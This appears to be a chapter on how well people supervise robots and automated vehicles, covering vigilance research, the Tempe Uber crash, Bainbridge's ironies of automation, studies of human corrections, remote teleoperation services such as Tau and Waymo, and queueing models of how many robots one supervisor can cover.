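Psychologists have studied how well people keep watch during long, dull tasks since the 1940s. In Mackworth's experiments, people looked for brief, occasional targets, such as a double step of a clock hand. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that performance reliably fell after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on results reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also reduced the decline markedly.

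Vigilance typically declines within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. The decline can be fairly modest; *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% over half an hour of a monotonous task. A supervisor who began by catching 90 of 100 faults would then catch about 76.

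Psychologists still disagree about the cause, which remains a central problem for the field according to Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*. Signal detection theory helps to separate the candidates. Suppose the supervisor's impression of a movement is a number that averages 0 for normal movements and $d'$ for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. She reports a fault whenever the number exceeds her criterion $k$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

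$$\text{faults reported} = \Phi(d'-k), \qquad \text{false reports} = \Phi(-k)$$

She will report fewer faults if they become harder for her to tell from normal movements (a smaller $d'$), if she becomes more reluctant to report them (a larger $k$), or if she looks away part of the time. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Supervisor | Faults reported | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh ($d'=2$, $k=1$) | 84% | 16% |
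| More reluctant ($d'=2$, $k=1.5$) | 69% | 7% |
| Less sensitive ($d'=1.5$, $k=1$) | 69% | 16% |
| Fresh, but looks away a third of the time | 56% | 11% |

A supervisor may miss faults because she has become reluctant to report them or because she has become less able to detect them. Both problems can produce the same number of misses, so distinguishing them requires counting false reports too. Klein and Feltmate describe an early conflict over which problem develops during a watch. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more reluctant, whereas J. Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less sensitive. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites a more recent argument that much of the decline is reluctance, driven by motivation and effort. If that holds for robots, a supervisor who has had complaints about her last three needless stops may benefit more from lighter consequences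 for stopping the robot than from a rest.

Rare faults are harder to catch than common ones. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1960s experiment in which between 2% and 36% of the displays contained a target. People reported a larger share of the targets when targets were common. A supervisor will therefore probably miss a larger share of a robot's faults as the robot improves and its faults become rarer.

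The length of each lapse also matters. Suppose she looks away for $g$ seconds once in every $C$ seconds, and a fault leaves her $s$ seconds to look up before it is too late to respond. She misses the fault if it starts during a glance with more than $s$ seconds still to run, so

$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{\max(0,\; g-s)}{C}$$

Suppose a supervisor must look at the robot within 3 seconds of a fault starting in order to catch it. If she looks away for 2 seconds in every 10, she misses no faults by looking away, although her eyes are off the robot 20% of the time. If she looks away for 10 seconds in every 100, her eyes are off it only 10% of the time, but she misses 7% of the faults.

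### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, and the operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera that faced the operator. The timings below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

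| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | – | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", losing her track at each change | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision, holds back braking for one second, gives no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Still holding back | Looks up |
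| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages as she takes over | Steers |
| 0.7 s after impact | – | Brakes |

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. In about the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

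The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian as the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, and stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds. This figure is cautious because it subtracts the car's stopping time from the 3.9 seconds without allowing for the extra time a braking car takes to reach the pedestrian. The car was 74 metres away and needed about 21 metres to stop, so a driver could have waited about 2.6 seconds, ignoring the short delay before the brakes take effect. By the time the operator looked up, even an instant response would probably not have stopped the car in time, though it would have slowed it considerably.

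Uber's engineers had made the operator the main protection in an emergency. They delayed automatic braking by a second because they feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. They had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to avoid radar interference. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the camera footage.

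Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. If she had responded as quickly to a collision warning, it would have had to sound about four seconds before impact for her to stop in time. But at that point the system still classified the pedestrian as a vehicle outside the car's path, so it had no basis for a warning.

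After the crash, Uber went back to having two operators in each car and installed a camera system that alerts the driver when she looks away from the road for several seconds. The driver no longer has to notice her own lapse in attention, which is hard to do while distracted.

### Noticing a fault and believing an alarm

The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, in which a person watches a system less closely than they should, usually because it seldom fails. Earlier research had found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. The NTSB's review of this research concluded that complacency is weaker in simple tasks, and that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare.

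Automation bias is a related problem in which supervisors look at the evidence but favour the machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it. If a robot proposes throwing away a carton of milk, a complacent supervisor doesn't check the carton, while a biased one reads a date next month and approves anyway because the planner's proposal sounded confident. Eye tracking would detect the complacency but not the bias. To measure bias, a tester has to include some wrong proposals and count how many the supervisor approves.

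People can also rely on a machine too little. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a study by Ephrath in which computer aid made the whole system perform worse. The operator still made the decisions, and checking the computer added to the work.

Alarms should regain a supervisor's attention when it wanders, but she learns from experience how often they are right. If the robot rarely fails, nearly all of its alarms can be false, and if the worst outcome is a misplaced cup, she may well be right to ignore them. Ignoring them becomes dangerous when the same sound is also used to warn of a tilting kettle. The share of failures caught is the monitor's detection rate multiplied by her response rate, so if the monitor detects 80% of failures and she acts on half of its alarms, together they catch 40%.

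Designers can reduce alarms by considering whether a person could help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, did this for a robot that explores tunnels while a remote operator suggests waypoints. They compared their method with alternatives including a fixed rule, which called the operator if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds.

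The learned alternative uses the robot's recent movement and the local map to decide when to request help. It is trained on recorded missions, with a reward for requests that led the robot to explore more ground and a penalty for those that did not. As a side task, the network predicts how much progress the robot would make with and without an intervention. In a user study with a physical robot, the learned alerts produced more progress per alert than the fixed rule and reduced the operators' workload.

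The method drops the usual assumption that human help is always good, which matters for robot arms too. But it rewards distance covered, so a policy trained this way might well not request help while the robot advances quickly into a tunnel it should never have entered.

### Understanding what the robot is doing

A supervisor who has noticed a problem still needs situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This takes time to build. Bainbridge describes process plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once must rely on very little information. A supervisor who looks up to find a robot arm motionless over an open drawer may not know whether it is waiting, stuck or about to pull.

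A display can shorten this stage. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) describes a screen for people who assist automated vehicles remotely. The screen marks the obstacle that caused the call for help, because earlier research found that marking the reason improves awareness and shortens reaction time. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) cites a user study in which people saw a robot's planned movements, such as those of its arm, in a headset. They worked faster and more accurately than people with a two-dimensional display.

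Neither finding applies directly to a VLA. If the policy outputs 0.83-second chunks, like the one described earlier, a display of its planned movement shows less than a second ahead, which is hardly longer than an alert person takes to react. A planner can show a whole step in advance, but the display would also include the planner's mistakes. If the planner chose the wrong cup, a crisp outline around it could make a supervisor more likely to accept the choice.

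The robot could also display how likely it is to succeed. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants decided whether they wanted a robot to do a task in their home, such as pouring corn from a bowl into a pan. For this task, the robot estimated that it would succeed 8 times in 10 and might fail by spilling the corn or not pouring it at all. It had succeeded 3 times in 5 on a similar task.

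These two figures don't contradict each other, since 3 successes in 5 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They can help a person decide whether to let the robot start, but once the bowl begins to tip, she can't use them to judge whether this attempt is going badly. The list of likely failures is probably more useful by then, because she can watch for them.

### Deciding and acting

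Skill affects both when people step in and how well they do it. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compares novices, intermediates and experts who set waypoints for a robot. Novices intervened early, while intermediates and experts waited until the robot met an obstacle. Experts then guided it away from the trouble, but novices and intermediates often put the waypoint in the wrong place, which led to slow recoveries and needless detours.

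Waiting to intervene makes sense when the robot can back out of a dead end and a needless intervention wastes time, but much less sense when the robot's hand is moving towards somebody's face. In the second case, a novice's habit of intervening early could be an advantage, provided she only has to stop the robot.

An operator needs longer to take over than to touch the controls. The operator in Tempe began to steer about a second after she looked up, but did not brake until about 1.7 seconds after. Measured by her first movement, the takeover would have seemed very quick. For a robot arm, the better measure is the time until the arm is moving safely or has stopped. With a many-jointed hand, the operator's first moments of control can cause the failure, as in the earlier case of the dropped drill.

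### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge combined these weaknesses into one argument about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which is mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when something abnormal happens. To take over well, the operator needs manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves and an up-to-date picture of its state. People acquire all three by controlling the process themselves, and automation takes that practice away.

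An experienced operator who has spent months watching a system may have lost her skill at controlling it. She usually has to take over after something has gone wrong, when she needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge also argues that monitoring a computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for a person. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The person can't follow them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate to begin with, the person has no good basis for judging the results either.

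She wrote that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Later evidence confirms that attention declines, but "can't" is too strong for a fall of 15% that short breaks can reduce. Her claim that people monitor reliable systems badly has held up well. Uber's fleet, for example, had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

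The Tempe crash is much weaker evidence for Bainbridge's point about lost skill. The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors, and she had driven manually less than 20 minutes earlier. She was also watching a television show, which is a more deliberate lapse than the drifting attention Bainbridge had in mind, although a system that rarely needs help makes it more tempting.

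Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people face an "impossible task" when they must monitor a machine that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. This applies only partly to today's household robots. Owners buy a robot that clears tables to save themselves the work, and most adults can clear a table better than it can. They can easily judge whether it is about to throw away good milk, but they can't judge finger forces or joint angles. Bainbridge's argument will apply to more of the job if robots come to outperform people.

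Bainbridge recommends a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't possible. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. She also argues that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller that quietly compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is out of control. A robot that keeps tightening its grip on a slipping jar could hide a problem in the same way.

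### Why a slow arm is different from a car

A car at 45 miles an hour covers 20 metres a second, while a slow-moving robot arm may cover 20 centimetres. Poor situation awareness does less harm when the supervisor can stop the machine first and work out what happened afterwards, as is often possible with the arm. Bainbridge makes the same distinction between a plant that can be shut down and an aircraft in flight, which somebody has to keep stable.

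Laboratory studies of vigilance may also exaggerate how often people would miss a robot's faults, because the targets in these studies are brief and often faint, while a stalled robot stays stalled until someone intervenes. Current robots also fail fairly often in unfamiliar places, so their supervisors get more practice than pilots get with engine failures. Neither point helps with a fault as brief as a hand squeezing too hard for a fifth of a second, and the extra practice will disappear as robots improve.

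In other respects the robot's supervisor is worse off than a driver or pilot. Most drivers have years of practice before they use an automated car, and road lanes show them where the car ought to go. Airlines train pilots on simulators. The new owner of a humanoid may never have controlled a robot hand, and with a generative policy she has no single correct path to compare the movement with. She may also be doing something else, such as cooking dinner, while she supervises. So a robot's safety calculation shouldn't use reaction times measured in cars without adjustment. The broader findings, that people miss more during long watches and when faults are rare, probably also apply to robots.

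### People who correct learned policies

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on robot arms. Eight people familiar with teleoperation each supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks, for 24 runs in all. They watched two camera views and could take over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that commands movement in several directions. The robot was learning from scratch or nearly so, which made it clumsier than a finished VLA.

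To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how promising each state and action was. The value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is high when the goal is close. They measured recent progress as

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$$

where $k$ is a number of control steps. People tended to take over after progress had levelled off or gone backwards for a while. How bad the robot's action was at that particular instant made little difference.

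A simple model based on stalled progress predicted 61% of the moments when people were intervening, while a model based on the quality of the current action predicted 45%. But only 17.5% of the progress model's predictions were right, which leaves much of why people step in unexplained. Waiting for a stall is reasonable when a robot stalls while handling a can, but it gives no protection against a fault that does its damage in a single step.

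The corrections were often poor. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of cases, which is surprising because people had chosen those moments to intervene. 83% of whole stretches of human control made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1% set the task back.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared the number of steps to the goal after a person's action, $n(s,a)$, with the number after the best action, $n(s,a^*)$:

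$$\text{suboptimality} = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

The average was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for human demonstrations of the task, so people seem to do worse when they take over partway through than when they do the job from the start. This would fit Bainbridge's account of operators who needed time to get a feel for the process. Lost skill can't explain the difference, since nobody making the corrections had spent months watching.

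These figures probably understate somewhat how well the participants did. A single control step can rarely triple the distance to the goal, so errors in the estimates may account for part of the 3.16. A good grasp from the right may also score poorly if the reference policy usually grasps from the left. The researchers had simplified the controls, so the participants couldn't rotate the gripper.

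Eight people with relevant experience often failed to improve on a half-trained robot, which is a good reason to test whether interventions help before counting them as a safeguard. Stopping may be a safer default than correcting, because a supervisor can stop the arm without knowing a better movement.

User studies of finished policies provide more evidence about workload and trust than about whether people judge correctly. In the Assistron study described earlier, Song and colleagues found that novices reported less effort with the VLA's help than with a joystick alone, but also less trust. Low trust may be appropriate if it keeps people watching. *BlenDAgger* (2026) compares blended control with full takeover in a study of 14 people who had almost no experience with robot arms. The participants rated statements such as "I knew when the robot needed to be corrected".

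A supervisor can agree with that statement and still be wrong. The ratings also varied in reliability. The scale for whether the robot helped people give corrections had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.48 (values above about 0.7 are usually acceptable), so its questions may not all have measured the same thing.

It is still largely unknown whether displaying a plan or confidence score helps people supervising a VLA intervene correctly. Researchers could test this fairly easily by inserting known faults into a robot's runs, showing the plan to half of the supervisors, and counting the faults each group stopped and the good runs each group interrupted.

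### Conditions for effective supervision

Six conditions follow from this evidence, and a developer can test each one with the actual robot and the people who will supervise it.

| Condition | Test | In Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Visible fault | People who are looking can tell inserted faults from normal runs | Yes, the pedestrian was in view |
| Enough time | Even slow responders finish before the harm occurs | Yes, 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive driver |
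| Credible alarm | It comes early enough, and people still respond after weeks of ordinary false alarms | No, it came 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Practised skill | Interventions end better than leaving the robot alone | Probably, as NTSB ruled out inexperience |
| Authority to stop | People stop the robot when unsure, and nobody penalises them for it | She could take over at any time |
| Safe state to stop in | Stopping at any point in the task does less harm than continuing | Yes, the car could brake |

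The Tempe case met nearly all of these conditions, and supervision still failed because the operator wasn't looking and no alarm prompted her to look. The first two conditions only help while somebody is watching. A developer who relies on them needs short shifts, regular breaks and a way to check where the supervisor is looking. If the supervisor is free to do other things, the alarm has to work well enough to replace constant watching.

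A demonstration with a fresh engineer who expects trouble is weak evidence of how well supervisors notice faults, judge them and take over. The tester should insert faults without warning, some of them late in a shift, and record the stage at which the supervisor fails. If a supervisor catches all 29 independent test faults, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that she catches at least 90% of faults of that kind. To claim 99% with the same confidence, the developer needs 299 tests without a miss.

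Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Frequent deliberate faults also keep people more alert than they would normally be. A simulator avoids the first problem, and it lets the tester replay each run without the intervention to see whether the person made things better. But people who know they are in a simulator may watch more closely than they would at home.

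Human supervision may be enough for some of a robot's faults but not others. A developer might rely on the supervisor to stop the robot from throwing out good milk, but still need an automatic force limit to keep it from breaking a glass.

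## Remote supervisors and how many robots each can cover

A robot that needs its own full-time supervisor costs at least that person's wages. Companies therefore want supervisors to work remotely and divide their time among several robots. How many robots one person can cover depends mainly on whether they have to watch each robot continuously or only respond when it requests help. In homes, each supervisor still handles one robot at a time. Warehouse and robotaxi companies assign each supervisor many more, because their robots send short questions and can usually wait for the answer.

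### 1X's NEO and the expert by appointment

1X, an American company, opened pre-orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025. It intends NEO to do basic chores alone, but for a job the robot doesn't know, the owner can book a session in Expert Mode. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the expert is a 1X employee in the United States who sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and directs its movements using a virtual-reality headset. Because this is teleoperation, each expert handles one robot for the whole session.

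The expert can connect only if the owner has scheduled the session and lets her in, by voice or on a phone. While she is connected, rings of light where the robot's ears would be glow in a different colour. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms that the robot must not enter. SMARTmania points out that these limits leave gaps. Blurring people doesn't hide letters on the table, and a robot that may not enter the bathroom can't clean it. The lights help only visitors who know what the colours mean.

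In addition to giving the expert a live view, 1X uses recordings of household tasks to improve NEO. In published answers quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, the company tells customers that it doesn't sell the data and that owners can opt out.

Booking an expert is a good way to teach a robot a new job, but an expert booked for Thursday evening can't help when the robot gets stuck on Tuesday afternoon. Between sessions, the owner is the supervisor. She can also steer NEO from anywhere with an app and a headset, though she will probably have had much less practice than the expert.

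It is unclear whether any customer has a NEO yet. In October 2026, 1X's order page still offered the robot for $20,000, with US deliveries starting in 2026. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* treats this as a plan rather than evidence of use. A month later, SMARTmania reported that the California factory was producing robots, but still wrote about the first owners in the future tense. In the best-known early test, NEO performed tasks for a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, but Fortune (2025) noted that none of them was autonomous. 1X was open about this.

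### A cleaning service with one operator per robot

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began taking bookings in August 2026 for a humanoid cleaner, an adapted version of the Unitree G1 that HomeBody also uses. The company selects which paying customers in the city receive the service. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, an October Reuters report (Frandino, 2026), describes the service as a bet that humanoids can cope with cluttered homes where earlier automation struggled.

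Accounts differ on how much the robot does alone. Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl told *MIT Technology Review* that it can already vacuum and mop without human help, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). But her co-founder Alexander Koch said in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robot doesn't know where to vacuum and that humans mostly direct this. Both could be true if the robot has learned to push a vacuum cleaner and a person tells it where to go. For beds and laundry, the operator performs the movements herself, and sensors transmit them for the robot to copy. Euronews (2026) reports that a trained operator controls each robot. This was still the arrangement in December, when Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026)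 described visits by two robots, each with its own operator.

The operator is also the main protection for people in the home. Koch said Tau's technicians watch to keep people and robots apart, and can put a robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor. Lying down avoids the fall that cutting the power would cause, but it takes time and clear floor space. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, warned in the same report that a fallen robot may thrash as it tries to get up, and that its grippers can pinch someone who tries to lift it.

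One of Tau's privacy measures weakens this supervision. The robot's microphones stay off, according to The Gadgeteer (2026), so the operator can talk to the resident through a speaker but can't hear a reply. If a resident shouts "stop", the operator will notice only if they are looking at her. A button on the robot or a phone would solve this without recording conversations.

Tau's cameras record the whole visit. The company also stores depth data and every movement the operator commands, and trains its AI on all of it. It doesn't blur faces, and it keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. Bedrooms and bathrooms are off limits unless the customer opts in. 1X says NEO owners can refuse to share training data and still use the robot, whereas Tau says recording is how its service works and the reason for its price.

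The remote link can fail. During the first visit *MIT Technology Review* booked, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl said heat had shut down the remote controller's equipment. A second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

The service is very small. TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* reported eight robots and nearly 100 cleanings in November 2026, while Weinzierl spoke of a couple of hundred. Tau wants to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in 2027. If each visit takes two robots an hour and each robot needs its own operator, that would require 2,000 operator-hours a week, or about 57 people each working 35 hours at the controls. If each person could cover four robots, about 14 people would be enough. Koch expects to phase the technicians out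 around 2028 or 2029, but Goldberg thinks robots need another decade before they can clean homes effectively.

Other services divide the work differently. Gatsby, also in San Francisco, says that its robot does routine work alone and that people take over harder tasks remotely, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robot cleans first US apartment*. In Shenzhen, the service described in The Straits Times' *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home* sends an engineer with the robot, along with a human housekeeper who does most of the cleaning. The engineer handled problems that a remote supervisor couldn't have, twice fixing a loose wire, helping the robot over the threshold and pulling out a rubbish bag that it couldn't remove.

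### Warehouse arms that ask where to grip

Warehouse robots need human help with much smaller problems. Plus One Robotics, a Texas company, makes software for arms that pick parcels and other items out of piles. When the software can't find a good place to grip, it sends an image to a remote worker, whom the company calls a crew chief. The worker marks where to grip, and the arm carries out the grasp. This is remote assistance because the robot keeps control of its movements.

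Plus One has advertised that one crew chief can cover up to 50 robots. That is a marketing figure, but it is plausible for this kind of work. If each arm attempts 600 picks an hour, 1% of them need help, and each answer takes 5 seconds, then 50 arms send 300 requests an hour, which take 25 minutes to answer. If a new kind of shiny packaging raised the rate to 3%, as it easily could, the requests would take 75 minutes to answer each hour, more than one crew chief can handle.

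Waiting does little harm here. The arm can stand still or try another parcel, and the image usually shows cardboard rather than somebody's bedroom.

### Waymo's remote assistance

Robotaxis are the best-documented case of one person supervising several robots in public places. Epoch AI finds that companies already use robots commercially for navigation but not for most household and industrial tasks. Waymo's experience is therefore a precedent for supervising household robots, but it doesn't establish how many of them one person can supervise.

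A Waymo car that meets an ambiguous situation can request help from a remote agent while it continues to make its own decisions. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and can suggest a lane or path (Tangermann, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*). A company spokesperson told the news site Decrypt that agents mostly answer multiple-choice questions (quoted in Blaze Media, *In Senate hot seat*, 2026). The car can reject the agent's suggestion, so the agent has less authority than KnowNo's user, whose choice the robot carries out.

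Waymo disclosed its staffing in a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, who had questioned its use of workers in the Philippines. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (Business Day, 2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time, across centres in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities. Their advice arrives within seconds on average, and the car often resolves the problem itself. A separate US team handles crashes and other incidents. Only that team may prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 3 km/h, and by then it had never done so outside training.

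A federal filing nine months later listed 2,895 vehicles in the fleet, or about 41 per agent. The real ratio on the road is lower because some cars are always parked or charging and the fleet may have grown in those nine months. If every car were driving, 70 agents could give each one at most 1.5 minutes of attention per hour.

Waymo told Markey that its agents are "not passively monitoring" the cars. This spares them long periods of monitoring, which people do badly, but a car then has to recognise when it needs help. Incidents with school buses show why this matters. By early 2026, there were reports of more than 20 Waymo cars in Austin and 6 in Atlanta passing stopped school buses, and the NTSB had opened an investigation, according to SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Waymo had already issued a software recall in December 2025. On 6 November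 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the date on which Waymo said it had fully deployed the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, and opening a query doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

An agent can prevent such an incident only if the car is uncertain enough to request help and the agent then reads the bus's signals correctly. A car that is confident but wrong drives past without requesting help, so hiring more agents wouldn't prevent those cases.

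| Arrangement | When a person connects | What she sees | What she controls | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO, Expert Mode | Owner books the session and admits her | Head cameras, people blurred | The robot's movements | 1 |
| Tau | Throughout the visit | Robot's cameras, faces visible | Where it goes, harder movements, safety mode | 1 |
| Plus One | The arm asks | Image of the items | The grasp | Up to 50, by the company's account |
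| Waymo | The car asks | Live exterior cameras | Suggestions that the car may reject | About 41, counting the whole fleet |

### Fan-out

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. Then

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

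If a household robot works for 30 minutes between requests and a supervisor takes 2 minutes to answer each one, the fan-out is 30/2 + 1 = 16 robots. While she helps one robot, the other 15 are working. Helping those 15 takes her 30 minutes, by which time the first robot needs her again.

This only works if the robots need help one at a time, with no gaps between requests. Real requests come at irregular times, so robots sometimes have to wait for her, and at other times she has nothing to do. She would also have to work her whole shift without a break. Designers may underestimate the interaction time too, because they count the time it takes to give an answer but not the time it takes to understand the scene. If a supervisor needs an extra minute to work out why the arm has stopped over an open drawer, the interaction time is 3 minutes and the fan-out falls from 16 to 11.

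Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula for how many drones one operator can supervise. They included the time a drone waits while the operator is busy with another and the time it waits before she notices its problem. Both kinds of waiting reduce the number of drones she can handle.

False alarms also take up a supervisor's time. In the earlier example of a robot that fails 5% of the time, about 70% of the alarms were false, so supervisors who take equally long over each alarm would spend about 70% of the time they spend on alarms checking robots that were doing fine.

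### Ten robots and one supervisor

A queue gives a better estimate. Let $N$ robots each send a request every $T$ minutes on average, at random moments, and let an answer take $s$ minutes on average, with many short answers and a few long ones. In the simplest model with one supervisor, the share of time she is busy is $\rho$ and the average wait before she starts on a request is $W$:

$$\rho = \frac{N s}{T}, \qquad W = \frac{\rho\, s}{1-\rho}$$

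With $T = 30$ and $s = 2$, ten robots keep the supervisor busy 67% of the time and wait 4 minutes on average. Fourteen robots keep her busy 93% of the time and wait 28 minutes, seven times as long, because a supervisor who is almost always busy has almost no spare time to clear a backlog. With 15 or more robots, the queue grows without limit, although the fan-out formula allows 16.

This model overstates the wait because it assumes that requests arrive at the same rate no matter how many robots are stuck, but a stopped robot doesn't send further requests. The figures on the right of the table assume instead that each robot sends a request after an average of 30 minutes of actual work, with the other assumptions unchanged.

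| Robots | Busy, simple model | Average wait, simple model | Busy, stopped robots silent | Average wait, stopped robots silent | Share of time each robot is stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 1 min | 31% | 0.6 min | 8% |
| 10 | 67% | 4 min | 59% | 1.9 min | 12% |
| 14 | 93% | 28 min | 78% | 3.9 min | 16% |
| 16 | over 100% | no limit | 86% | 5.4 min | 20% |

The waits on the right are much shorter, but this is partly because the robots do less work. With 16 robots, each one is stopped for a fifth of the time, compared with 6% under perfect turn-taking. A cleaning service might accept that, but it might be too much for someone who relies on a robot to bring her medicine. The averages also don't show the longest waits. Even with ten robots, just under half of the requests get an immediate answer.

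Requests are answered sooner when supervisors share a queue than when each has their own robots. In the simple model, two people who jointly cover twenty robots cut the average wait from 4 minutes to 1.6, since one can answer while the other is stuck on a long problem. If 70 people shared one queue and each was busy 67% of the time, hardly any request would wait. This probably helps Waymo answer within seconds, although agents may specialise by region, which would split the queue. A household robot company gets the same benefit only if any supervisor can help in any home, which means more strangers see inside each home.

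### When every robot asks at once

All of these formulas assume that robots need help independently of one another, which isn't true of robots that run the same model. If an update makes the model worse at recognising glass doors, every robot in the fleet that encounters one may ask for help on the same evening.

If ten robots request help from one supervisor at the same moment and each answer takes 2 minutes, the last robot waits 18 minutes and the average wait is 9. Sharing a queue between supervisors doesn't shorten these waits, because twenty robots with two supervisors wait just as long. If all 2,895 cars in Waymo's fleet requested help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about 21 minutes to answer them all.

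A bad update can also raise the rate of requests for as long as it is in use. Suppose the ten household robots now ask after every 15 minutes of work instead of every 30. Each is then stopped about a third of the time, up from 12%. The company can limit the damage by installing an update on a few robots first and keeping the previous version ready.

Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a large power cut switched off traffic lights. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* reports that many robotaxis stood still in busy streets, and says this shows how much they rely on an internet connection. Waymo's account, published that month, gives a different cause. It says the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from an agent as a precaution. During the power cut, so many cars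 sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in the road for a reply, which added to the congestion.

A network fault is worse in one way, since the robots can't reach anyone. Their requests may all arrive at once when the connection returns. Until then, the supervisor can't stop a robot remotely, so people in the home need a way to stop it that works without the network.

A robot has to be able to wait safely for much longer than the average supervisor response time. It should ask for help before starting a step that is unsafe to pause, so that it waits beside the kettle rather than with the kettle tilted over a cup. If a problem arises during a task, it should first put down what it is holding, turn off any tap or burner it has turned on, and move out of the doorway. While it waits, it must keep its balance and keep checking for people nearby. If no answer comes within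 a set time, it should give up the task and tell someone in the home. When an answer comes, the robot must check the scene again before it acts, as it does after any stop.

Some tasks, such as carrying a heavy pot down a flight of stairs, have no safe place to pause. A robot that might need remote help partway through such a task shouldn't start it unless a supervisor is already connected.

### Research on sharing people among robots

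Researchers have looked for ways to direct a limited supply of human attention to the robots that need it most. Hoque and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed to judge such methods by their return on human effort. Leaving out a scaling factor for the numbers of people and robots, this is

$$\text{return on human effort} \propto \frac{\text{total reward earned by the fleet}}{1 + \text{total human help}}$$

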